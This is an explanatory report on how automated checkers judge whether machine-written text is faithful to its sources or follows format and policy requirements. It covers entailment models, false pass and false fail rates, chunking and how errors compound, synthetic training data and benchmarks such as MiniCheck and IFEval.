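# Accuracy and adversarial robustness of automated checkers for generated text

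## What does an automated checker do, and how can it be wrong?

An automated checker is a program that tests whether machine-written text meets a stated requirement. The requirement may concern format, tone or a company's policy, but much of the research concerns faithfulness, meaning that a given document supports every statement in the text. Developers use checkers to stop bad output before anyone reads it and to rank language models.

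Language models break that requirement fairly often. The company Vectara has each model summarize thousands of articles for a public ranking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the "hallucination rate", or share of summaries with unsupported content, for the latest models from four leading developers (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic) in late October 2026. The rates ranged from 6.5% for the best to 19.2% for the worst. Vectara's own checker, rather than a person, judged the summaries, so these percentages are the rates at which the checker rejected each model's output, and they include the checker's errors.

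Paying people to check every answer a chatbot gives would be too expensive. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) point out in *MiniCheck* that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

### A summary and its article

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for this task, gives an example. A news text reported that Phyllis Schlafly, a leading figure in the US conservative movement, had died aged 92. A model's summary gave her age as 87.

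The model that wrote the summary is the *generator*, and the news text is the *source*. The *requirement* is that the source support everything in the summary. A *checker* receives both texts and returns a pass or a fail, and here it should return a fail.

The checker compares the summary only with its source, so a faithful summary of a bad article passes. If the newspaper had misprinted the age, a summary that repeated the misprint would meet the requirement, and one that silently corrected it would not. *TRUE* deliberately adopts this strict reading because what counts as true in the world depends on who is judging, whereas two texts can be compared directly.

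Many checkers are small models trained for this one job, usually with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. The alternative is a *judge*, a general-purpose large language model given the two texts and written instructions to compare them. Vectara has used both. Its ranking began with a small trained detector called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a later version based on a judge, whose instructions include examples of errors that human readers marked.

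A checker may read a whole summary at once or take one sentence at a time. A single sentence or statement checked on its own is called a *claim*. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) applies a strict rule under which a whole response counts as unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported.

### Entailment and its three labels

Most faithfulness checkers are based on an older language-processing task called *entailment*, or natural language inference. A program receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

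In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) defined the labels through their instructions to about 2,500 paid writers. Each writer saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true (entailed), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradicted). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed example, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as contradicted. The second is neutral because the dogs might not be puppies and there might not be a stick. The resulting 570,152 labelled pairs were enough to train neural networks.

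Current wording is a little softer than the instructions to the caption writers, who had to be definite. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), a judge must decide whether the hypothesis is "most likely true" given the premise.

In faithfulness checking, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The article about Schlafly entails the claim that she died in Missouri and contradicts the claim that she died at 87. A claim that she died after a long illness would be neutral, because the article neither supports nor contradicts it.

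Most checkers then merge "contradicted" and "neutral" into "not supported". *Rome was built in 1776* (2021), a study of factual errors in chatbot replies, does this, as do *TRUE* and *MiniCheck*. The main reason is that the requirement is support, and an invented illness lacks support just as a wrong age does. Contradictions are also rare in the data that Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled from the output of recent models, so a separate label for them would rarely be used.

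The line between contradiction and neutral is unclear anyway. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking but are neutral if they describe different boats, and the wording doesn't settle which. Merging the two labels removes the need to decide.

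It doesn't help separate "neutral" from "entailed", which people also disagree about. One premise in the collection describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis calls her a happy woman in a fairy costume. Of five annotators, three chose neutral, one entailed and one contradicted. All five labels matched on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues sent for rechecking. Researchers measure a checker's errors against human labels, and some of those labels could reasonably have been different.

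### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A small checker usually computes a *score* from the two texts, commonly between 0 and 1, where a higher number means stronger support. Someone then chooses a *threshold*, and texts that score above it pass. *MiniCheck* uses a threshold of 0.5, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. Raising the threshold lets fewer bad texts through but fails more good ones.

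So a checker can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a text that breaks the requirement and passes anyway, like the Schlafly summary if it scored 0.6. A *false fail* is a text that meets the requirement and fails anyway, which would happen if a fair paraphrase of the article scored 0.4. Each error has its own rate:

- The false pass rate, α, is the share of bad texts that pass.
- The false fail rate, β, is the share of good texts that fail.

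The two rates have different denominators. An α of 30% means that 30 of every 100 *bad* texts pass, not that 30% of the passed texts are bad. Confusing these two meanings is probably the easiest mistake to make with such figures.

False passes and false fails also do different kinds of harm. A false pass puts an error in front of a reader who may believe someone has checked it. A false fail takes up an expert's time and leads people to ignore the checker, as Hobbs and Hinson observe of review work.

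Published papers rarely use these names. They mostly use "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings swap depending on whether "positive" stands for "supported" or "defective". Godbole and Jia treat a supported claim as positive, so their false positive rate is α. *TRUE* aims to detect inconsistent text, so it treats inconsistency as positive, and a false positive is a good text that fails. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses the term the same way. It reports that one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, flagged correct database queries as defective in 47% of cases, on a sample of only 15. The paper counts these as false positives, which corresponds to a β of 47% in the terms used here.

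*MiniCheck* implies two opposite meanings of "false positive". Its introduction calls for a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct, which makes sense only if a false positive is a correct statement that fails the check. But the paper codes supported claims as 1 and unsupported claims as 0, and by that convention a false positive is an unsupported claim that passes. Averaging "false positive rates" from several papers would mix these two errors. From here on, this report gives every published figure as a false pass rate or a false fail rate, regardless of the term used in the original paper.

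### A thousand texts

How far a user can trust a pass depends on both the checker's error rates and π, the share of good text among everything it checks.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 summaries and 900 are faithful, so π is 90%. If the checker has an α of 30% and a β of 10%, it passes 30 of the 100 unfaithful summaries and fails 90 of the 900 faithful ones.

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
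| Good summaries | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Bad summaries | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 summaries that pass, 30 are bad, or 3.6%. Without the checker, 10% of the summaries readers saw would have been bad. Of the 160 summaries that fail, 90 are good, or 56%, even though the checker wrongly fails only one good summary in ten. This happens because there are 900 good summaries and only 100 bad ones, so failing 10% of the good ones rejects more summaries than failing 70% of the bad ones.

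In general:

- share of passed texts that are bad = (1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π(1 − β)]
- share of failed texts that are good = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

Suppose the same checker, with α and β unchanged, is used on a worse generator that gets only half its summaries right. It passes 450 good summaries and 150 bad ones, so a quarter of the passed summaries are bad. Of the 400 it fails, only 50, or 12.5%, are good. A summary that passes is therefore much less likely to be good than it was with the better generator, and one that fails is much more likely to be bad.

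The share of supported claims can differ this much between real datasets. In LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark that pools human-labelled claims from 11 datasets, 92% of the test claims from RAGTruth are supported, compared with 23% of those from REVEAL.

The rates in the example are close to measured ones. Godbole and Jia tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter successor to the *MiniCheck* models, and found an average α of 30.6% and an average β of 16.0%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checking tool, measured two commercial models that they used as components. Both had an α of about 34%, and their β values were 11% and 12%.

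### One number for two errors

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here because a checker that passes everything without reading it gets 90%, while the checker in the first example gets 88% (880 of 1,000 verdicts).

*Balanced accuracy* corrects this by giving good and bad texts equal weight, however many there are of each. It is the mean of 1 − β, the share of good texts that pass, and 1 − α, the share of bad texts that fail. In the example, it is the mean of 90% and 70%, or 80%. The program that passes everything scores 100% on good texts and 0% on bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

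AggreFact-CNN, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, shows the difference between plain and balanced accuracy on real summaries. Its test portion has 501 good summaries and 57 bad ones. One of the two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson measured passed 97.4% of the good summaries, but it also passed 36 of the bad ones. Its plain accuracy is about 91%, barely better than the 90% it would get by passing everything. Its balanced accuracy is 67%, which better reflects how many bad summaries it missed.

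Balanced accuracy still combines two error rates into one figure, so very different checkers can get the same score. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo acting as a judge scored 60.8% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 60.0%. But the judge had an α of 47% and a β of 32%, while the small checker had an α of 33% and a β of 47%. A publisher worried about printing invented facts should prefer the small checker for its lower α, and one with few staff to review rejected text should prefer the judge for its lower β.

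All these figures hold at one threshold. A *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of good texts that pass against the share of bad texts that pass at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But a user runs the checker at a single threshold, and even a large area does not determine α and β at that threshold.

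## How does a small entailment model check a text against a source?

The score that a threshold turns into a pass or a fail usually combines many smaller scores. A small entailment model handles short texts best, so the checker cuts up both the source and the generated text and compares the pieces. It takes four steps:

1. Split the generated text into claims, usually one per sentence.
2. Split the source into *chunks*, which may be single sentences, paragraphs or passages of several hundred words.
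3. Give the entailment model each pair of one chunk and one claim, and record how strongly the chunk supports the claim.
4. Combine these scores into one score per claim, and then into a verdict on the text.

A three-sentence summary and an article in twenty chunks make 60 pairs.

Separating a sentence from the surrounding text can make it unclear. "She resigned in May" is hard to check without the previous sentence, which names her. The usual remedy, *decontextualization*, is to have a language model rewrite each sentence so that it can be understood alone. *MiniCheck* reports a test of this on seven datasets. GPT-4 changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight checkers became more accurate on average. This is probably because the source in these datasets already tends to be about the right person, so a model can infer who "she" is.

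### Whole documents and sentence pairs

In 2019 and 2020, researchers gave ready-made entailment models a whole article as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis, with poor results. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes two of these attempts. Falke and colleagues (2019) used entailment scores to choose among candidate summaries and found that this could increase the number of errors. Kryscinski and colleagues (2020) measured an accuracy of 52% on a two-way choice, barely better than guessing.

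Laban and colleagues put the failure down to the length of the texts. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, much like the photo captions that Bowman and colleagues collected, and in pilot experiments they broke down on documents of 50 sentences or more. One example in the paper has a source of four sentences and a summary of three, and the source doesn't support the last summary sentence. When the model received both texts whole, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When it received one source sentence and one summary sentence at a time, it gave these scores:

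| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The error shows up in the third column. The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, which measures the source's best support for that sentence, and averages the three to get 0.67. A single high score may be a fluke, so a second version uses all the scores in the column. It sorts them into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin.

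With a model trained on MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset, the simpler version's balanced accuracy on six sets of summaries rose from 56.4% for whole texts to 70.3% for sentence pairs. Splitting only the summary (57.4%) or only the source (58.7%) hardly helped. When the training data also included VitaminC, a collection of claims and evidence drawn largely from Wikipedia edits, splitting made no difference, and the model scored 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs. The early failures were therefore probably due as much to the training data as to the length of the input, and splitting partly compensated for training only on short premises. The version with learned weights did somewhat better, at 74.4%.

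Comparing pairs of sentences can also fail, because a summary sentence often combines facts from two places in the article and no single source sentence supports all of it. AlignScore, which Yuheng Zha and colleagues released in 2023, instead split the source into chunks of about 350 words. It compared each sentence of the generated text with every chunk, kept the sentence's highest score and averaged these scores, as SummaC did.

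The larger change was in the training data. AlignScore's developers had converted data from seven language tasks into 4.7 million pairs of texts, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024). For instance, a reading-comprehension question and its correct answer became a claim that the passage supports, and the question with a machine-made wrong answer became an unsupported claim. Some of these machine-made answers matched the correct ones, so the model was learning from false labels. Wang and colleagues removed such examples and kept about a tenth of the data. With the same underlying model, the area under the ROC curve rose slightly, from 83.2% to 84.1%.

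They also found odd gaps in what AlignScore had learned from its 4.7 million examples. It gave 0.98 to a correct claim that a mountain range is typically 2,000 ft high, but 0.02 to the same claim without the comma in "2,000". Wang and colleagues added synthetic examples in which a language model either rephrased a number ("100" as "one hundred") or changed it ("100" to "101").

### Any chunk, every claim

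Researchers now use SummaC and AlignScore mainly as baselines, but the maximum survives in their successors. Write M(d, c) for the score that the model gives to chunk d and claim c, and t for the threshold. With n chunks and m claims, the two standard rules are:

- A claim passes if *any* chunk supports it: S(c) = max[M(d₁, c), …, M(dₙ, c)] > t
- A text passes only if *every* claim passes: min[S(c₁), …, S(cₘ)] > t

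The second rule is stricter than the average that SummaC and AlignScore used. In the table above, the lowest of the three sentence scores is 0.04, so the summary fails. The average is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.5 the summary would pass despite its error. Averaging also gets more lenient as texts get longer, since one invented sentence among ten can lower the average by at most 0.1. It is therefore a poor fit when the source must support everything in the text.

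Taking the maximum also assumes that a single chunk contains all the evidence for a claim. If an article introduces a company's founder in its opening paragraph and reports her arrest two thousand words later, neither chunk alone may support "The company's founder was arrested", so the claim fails even though the full article supports it. *MiniCheck* states this assumption and reports no need to relax it on its datasets, but notes that those datasets don't require evidence from widely separated places.

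### How the errors compound

Both rules multiply the model's opportunities to be wrong. Take a claim that the source does not support, and suppose that each chunk has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold by mistake. Suppose also that the mistakes are *independent*, meaning that an error on one chunk makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The claim fails, as it should, only if the model gets every chunk right. If a is the false pass rate for one chunk, then:

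- false pass rate for the claim = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose a checker splits the source into twenty chunks and accepts a claim if the model finds support for it in any chunk. If the model wrongly finds support in one chunk in fifty, and its errors are independent, the checker passes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of unsupported claims.

The rule for whole texts does the same to false fails. If the checker wrongly fails a good claim with probability b, a text made of m good claims gets through only when all m pass:

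- false fail rate for the text = 1 − (1 − b)ᵐ

If a checker wrongly fails 5% of good claims, a text with ten good claims has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of having at least one claim failed, which fails the whole text. A biography with 26 facts, the low end of the range mentioned earlier, would fail 74% of the time with nothing wrong in it. To keep the false fail rate for a ten-claim text to 5%, the checker could wrongly fail only about one good claim in 200.

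This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. If the model wrongly accepts a claim on one chunk, perhaps because the claim repeats names that occur throughout the article, it is likely to accept it on others. In the extreme case, the model accepts the same 2% of unsupported claims on every chunk, and the false pass rate stays at 2% however many chunks there are. Without assuming how the errors relate, the false pass rate for twenty chunks could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and the false fail rate for ten claims anywhere from 5% to 50%. If errors tend to occur together, as seems likely, the true rates are below the 33% and 40% calculated by assuming independence.

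Each rule also reduces the opposite error. A good claim fails only if its score is too low against every chunk, and a bad text passes only if all its claims pass. Suppose a text has ten claims and one is bad, and the checker passes bad claims 30% of the time and fails good ones 5% of the time. The text then passes with probability 0.30 × 0.95⁹, or 19%. In about 11 cases out of 100, the bad claim passes and the checker stops the text only by luck, because it wrongly fails at least one good claim.

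This arithmetic favors large chunks. The sources in ClaimVerify, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, average about 1,840 words. Splitting such a source into 500-word chunks gives a bad claim four chances to pass, so a 2% error rate per chunk becomes 8%. With about 90 single-sentence chunks, the same rate becomes 84%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model may well err more often on each longer chunk. Still, *MiniCheck* reports that switching SummaC from sentences to paragraphs improved its accuracy on the paper's benchmark. The paper's own main model uses 500-word chunks.

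### Training by deleting sentences

A longer chunk helps only if the model can combine information from several of its sentences. Older entailment datasets had few examples that required this, and human-labelled errors from real language models were too scarce to spare for training. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to build examples in which removing one sentence from the source makes a supported claim unsupported.

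One method, *claim-to-document*, starts from about 400 claims that people wrote for Wikipedia. Here is how it would treat an invented claim, "Marta Lind is a chemist and is older than her brother Jon":

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts: Marta is a chemist, and Marta is older than Jon.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the second fact these might be "Marta Lind was born in 1950" and "Her brother Jon was born in 1953".
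3. GPT-4 writes a short document that includes all four sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without the sentence about Jon's birth. Nothing now shows who is older, so the new document does not support the claim.

The second document still supports the smaller claim "Marta Lind is a chemist", so it supplies both a positive and a negative example. The full claim also appears with both labels, because only one of the documents supports it. A model therefore can't learn the labels from the claim or the document alone and has to compare the two. Deleting a sentence often leaves the claim supported by other sentences, and GPT-4 rejected 53% of the supposedly unsupporting documents for this reason.

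*Document-to-claim* reverses the order and starts from about 300 real news articles. The researchers cut each article into three roughly equal parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence, which becomes a claim. They then delete the sentences of that part one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges which facts in the claim still have support. They also test each claim against the other two parts of the article, which may repeat the same information. The resulting documents are more natural than those from the first method, but every label depends on GPT-4's judgment.

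The two methods produced about 7,000 examples each. The researchers added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset written to fool existing models, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the mixture. Its average balanced accuracy on their benchmark was 74.7%, compared with 59.9% when the synthetic examples were left out of training. They also trained AlignScore further on the 14,000 synthetic examples alone, equal to 0.3% of its earlier training data, which raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%.

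The elaborate construction seems to matter. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to insert errors into its summary sentences, a model trained on the result did worse than chance on held-out claim-to-document examples. But when three of the researchers reread 80 training examples, they agreed with only about four labels in five. Many of the disputes were over reasonable inferences, such as whether a couple who lived in a town after their wedding had also married there.

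### Splitting sentences into facts

A sentence can contain several facts and be wrong about only one. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence saying that some airlines argue they can do nothing about bad weather or labor disputes, and that experts disagree. It contains four facts: what airlines argue about weather, what they argue about labor, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the source, an expert accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labor, so only the experts' disagreement about weather lacks support.

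It seems natural to check these *atomic facts* separately and to pass the sentence only if all of them pass. Several earlier systems did so. The *MiniCheck* researchers tried it with eight checkers in 2024 and found no reliable benefit:

| Checker | Change in average balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | +0.5 |
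| GPT-4 as a judge | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | +0.1 |
| MiniCheck, main model | −1.4 |
| QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions | −1.9 |
| SummaC, learned version | −3.3 |

Most sentences in the benchmark contain two to four facts, so splitting them also took two to four times as much computation. By the compounding formula, a checker that wrongly fails 5% of good facts will wrongly fail 14% of good sentences with three facts, which may partly explain the losses. Splitting has to catch enough extra errors to make up for that. The main MiniCheck model was also trained on multi-fact claims, so it had less to gain from splitting. Splitting is still useful for showing which part of a sentence fails. When there is no source at hand, searching for each fact may also find evidence that a search for the whole sentence would miss.

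### Training data since MiniCheck

Developers of most later small checkers still use synthetic examples but try to make them harder. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how many linked facts a reader must combine to verify a claim. For example, verifying "The mayor's brother designed the bridge" takes at least two facts: who the mayor's brother is and who designed the bridge. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71% of the supported claims needed only one fact. In real summaries and answers written by language models, the share was between 43% and 51%.

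To close the gap, they had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph of people, places and things joined by relations. A program picked a path of three or four relations, and GPT-4o wrote a claim covering the whole path. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o removed one relation from the document. The label follows from how the example was made, so no model has to judge whether the claim still has support, although a careless deletion can presumably leave some support in the document. Adding these examples, and others made from existing multi-step questions, to MiniCheck's data raised average balanced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points, depending on the underlying model.

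Lei and colleagues also tested whether checkers use the evidence. For each supported claim that depended on several source sentences, they deleted one of those sentences. A checker that had passed the claim should now fail it. AlignScore did so for 18% of the claims it had passed, the MiniCheck model built on RoBERTa for 34%, and the FactCG model built on RoBERTa for 54%. Some of the remaining passes may be defensible, if the rest of the document hints at the missing fact, but there are too many for that to explain them all. The checkers' verdicts seem to depend in large part on a general resemblance between claim and source.

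*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter checker trained on claims that span several documents. To create each claim, a large model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article ("Computers can execute programs"), asks a question about it ("What is a computer program?") and answers it from another article. After several rounds, the model writes a claim that depends on all the facts. To make a negative example, it withholds some of the articles or alters a detail in the claim.

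Seo and colleagues trained a model on 25,200 such examples plus 57,000 from ANLI, and compared it with a model trained on ANLI alone. They measured F1 averaged over the two labels. F1 is high only when a checker finds most of the items with a given label and seldom applies that label wrongly. The extra data helped mainly with claims similar to those it contained. F1 rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, a set of claims that need several steps of reasoning, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. On the LLM-AggreFact examples, it rose only from 80.8 to 81.1.

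The same pattern appears in *FISCAL* (2025), which retrained the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on synthetic financial claims. Accuracy rose by 15 points, from 71.7% to 86.7%, on test data from the same generator, but by only 6 and 4 points on two outside financial datasets.

Several recent checkers write a justification along with the verdict. For *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic claims from web pages. They used preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *InFi-Check* (2026) provides 15,660 training examples that link each sentence of a claim to the source sentences behind it.

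Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, went furthest in rewarding good explanations. They had a large reasoning model write explanations for existing training examples. They discarded any example where its verdict contradicted the known label, or where the explanation did not make the correct label more probable to the 8-billion-parameter model they were training. They also kept only examples that helped that model with at least half of a varied set of other cases. They trained the model on the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. It received one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if an untrained model reached the right verdict after reading its explanation. The last reward is ingenious but loose, because an explanation that merely stated the correct verdict, without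 pointing to any evidence, might well earn it too.

### Marking the unsupported words

Other checkers mark unsupported words directly instead of judging whole claims. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a model with 396 million parameters to read the source documents, question and answer together and estimate the probability that each *token* of the answer (a word or piece of a word) is unsupported. Neighboring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a marked span. The training data was RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 answers and summaries in which people had highlighted the errors. In one example, the source says that the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the answer says "highest 75%". A span marker should highlight just those two words, while a sentence-level checker would reject the whole sentence.

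LettuceDetect takes up to 4,096 tokens at once, and the longest RAGTruth example has 2,632, so it avoids the false passes that come from splitting a text into chunks and taking the maximum score. The strict rule still applies to the answer as a whole, because one marked span is enough to reject it. Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder than finding the answers that contain errors. LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 79.2% for identifying those answers, but 58.9% for the overlap between its highlighting and the annotators'.

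A successor handles up to 32,768 tokens and extends the method to computer code and the output of programming tools. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a correct answer and has a language model propose a small harmful edit, such as replacing a real function name with a plausible invented one. A program applies the edit and records exactly which characters are wrong. It rejects edits that cover too much of the answer or contain giveaway words such as "incorrect", and about half of the attempts on code fail these checks. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 on the overlap measure for code, compared with 0.17 for the older LettuceDetect. But the test errors came from the same editing process as the training errors. *MiniCheck* excluded two datasets from its benchmark because their errors were deliberate and therefore unlike the ones models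 make by accident, and the same objection applies here.

Two other methods from 2026 measure the source's influence on each word. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures inside a language model how strongly the retrieved documents affected each token, and marks the tokens they barely affected. It also tracks indirect influence, because a word may depend on an earlier word that already carried the information over from the document. It then smooths the results, since errors often span several consecutive words.

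*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) instead hides a phrase of the output and has a model search the source for it. The phrase's score is the confidence of its best match, which applies SummaC's maximum to phrases. Training penalizes the model when an unsupported phrase scores above one limit or a supported phrase scores below another. The best match also shows the user where the evidence is.

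Span markers have so far performed poorly outside the data they were trained on. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested several of them on 6,461 human-annotated texts from six tasks. LettuceDetect scored 0.83 for overlap on questions from RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.20 on biographies. Some of the shortfall may come from the annotations, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the quartile example, an annotator could just as reasonably have marked only the word "highest".

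## How are requirements such as format, tone or policy checked?

Many requirements don't involve a source. For example, a company may want every reply to a complaint to apologize, stay under 150 words and never promise a refund. An entailment model can still test for the apology. It takes the reply as the premise and the requirement, written as a statement such as "This reply apologizes", as the hypothesis, whereas in a faithfulness check the source is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis. The model scores how strongly the reply supports the statement.

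### From categories to requirements

The reversed test comes from *zero-shot classification*, which means sorting texts into categories without labelled examples of those categories. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) turned each category into a sentence, such as "this text is about sports", "this text expresses anger" or "the people there need shelter". They trained BERT, an early language model, on existing entailment datasets and used it to score each sentence against the text. Adding a category to this system requires writing only one new sentence.

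A combination of three such models put only 45.7% of texts from Yahoo under the right one of ten topics, where always naming the same topic would get 10%. On emotions, which are closer to what a tone requirement covers, the F1 was just 25%. A checker's task is also harder in one respect. A model choosing among ten topics can score them all too high and still rank the right one first, but a checker usually compares the score for one hypothesis with one threshold, so the score itself has to be right.

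That score depends heavily on wording. Yin and colleagues replaced each topic's name with its dictionary definition, so that "sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". The three models' accuracy fell from 44.9% to 14.5%, from 43.4% to 17.2% and from 42.0% to 25.3%. The meaning had hardly changed, but an article about a football match is much more likely to contain words close to "sports" than words close to "diversion". The models also recognized a need for "water" or "food" better than a need for "regime change", which Yin and colleagues attribute partly to common words being easier to match with the text. *LIME* (2022) also describes entailment classifiers as relying heavily on word patterns and varying widely in accuracy between subject areas.

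In the company example, the same reply could therefore score above the threshold with one wording, such as "This reply apologizes", and below it with another, such as "The writer expresses regret for the inconvenience", so a threshold chosen for one wording may not suit another.

### Counts, prohibitions and whole texts

There are few published tests of small entailment models on instructions about format, tone or policy. Yin and colleagues ran the closest experiments, which cover topics, emotions and emergencies. The case against using these models for some other requirements is based on how they work and on the failures of larger models, not on measured error rates.

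*Counting* is the clearest case. "This reply has fewer than 150 words" describes the reply itself, whereas entailment training mostly concerns the events that a text describes. The people who wrote captions for Bowman and colleagues had to say what was true of a photograph, so they had no reason to write "The caption has seven words". Counting letters is harder still, because a language model reads tokens rather than individual letters. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to write two sentences without the letter "e". One sentence of the response, "A fox hops near a lone tree", breaks the rule in three words, but nothing in its meaning shows this.

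A *prohibition* causes a different problem, because a reply can comply with it without saying so. Suppose the requirement is "This reply does not mention a price" and the reply is "Your order will ship on Monday". An entailment model may well label the hypothesis "neutral", and a checker that merges "neutral" with "contradicted" then fails a good reply. The checker can instead test the opposite statement, "This reply mentions a price", and fail the reply if the score is high, but then a reply that does mention a price passes whenever the model misses it.

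When a requirement applies to the whole text but the checker scores it in chunks, the right way to combine the scores depends on the requirement. A reply that must contain an apology can pass if any chunk contains one. A reply that must stay polite throughout passes only if every chunk is polite. Under that second rule, a longer polite text is more likely to fail by mistake, just as a text with more claims is. Neither rule works for a requirement that the reply not repeat itself, because two chunks can each be free of repetition and still say the same thing.

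### Requirements that code can check

An ordinary program counts words without error, uses almost no computing power and returns the same result every time. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses such programs to check responses. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, including a minimum number of words, no commas, and an exact closing phrase.

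The remaining errors occur when the program's test differs from what the user meant. For example, one instruction asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks prevent an exact match and a good response fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser test, which also checks the response with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. GPT-4 followed every instruction on 79.3% of prompts under the looser test, compared with 76.9% under the strict one.

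Giving a response eight chances to pass can let through one that breaks the rule, just as comparing a claim with many chunks can let through a false claim. A 153-word reply breaks a 150-word limit but passes once the program drops an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report the loose score only alongside the strict one.

Someone also has to write a program for each type of instruction. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks, and wrote 58 new ones with their own checking code. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, hand the programming to a language model:

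1. The model splits the instruction into separate constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine.
2. It decides which constraints need code and which need a judge.
3. For a constraint such as a word count, it writes a short Python program. For one such as tone, it writes a prompt and judges the text itself.
4. A logic solver combines the verdicts into a pass or a fail.

They tested this on 820 pieces of writing, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. Every checker in the table uses GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the rates follow from the paper's counts of errors:

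| Checker | False pass rate (α) | False fail rate (β) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one verdict on the whole instruction | 81% | 0.5% |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 10% | 44% |
| Judge playing three roles that debate | 27% | 15% |
| One judge verdict per constraint, plus solver | 19% | 13% |
| Code where suitable, judge elsewhere, plus solver | 5% | 5% |

The plain judge passed 347 of the 429 bad texts. It tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them, so a text with the right topic and tone passed even when its length was wrong. Separate verdicts on each constraint removed most of these false passes, and code removed most of the rest. The benchmark favors code, though, because eight of its ten types of constraint can be checked by counting. A newer judge, or one that can run programs, might depend less on these additions.

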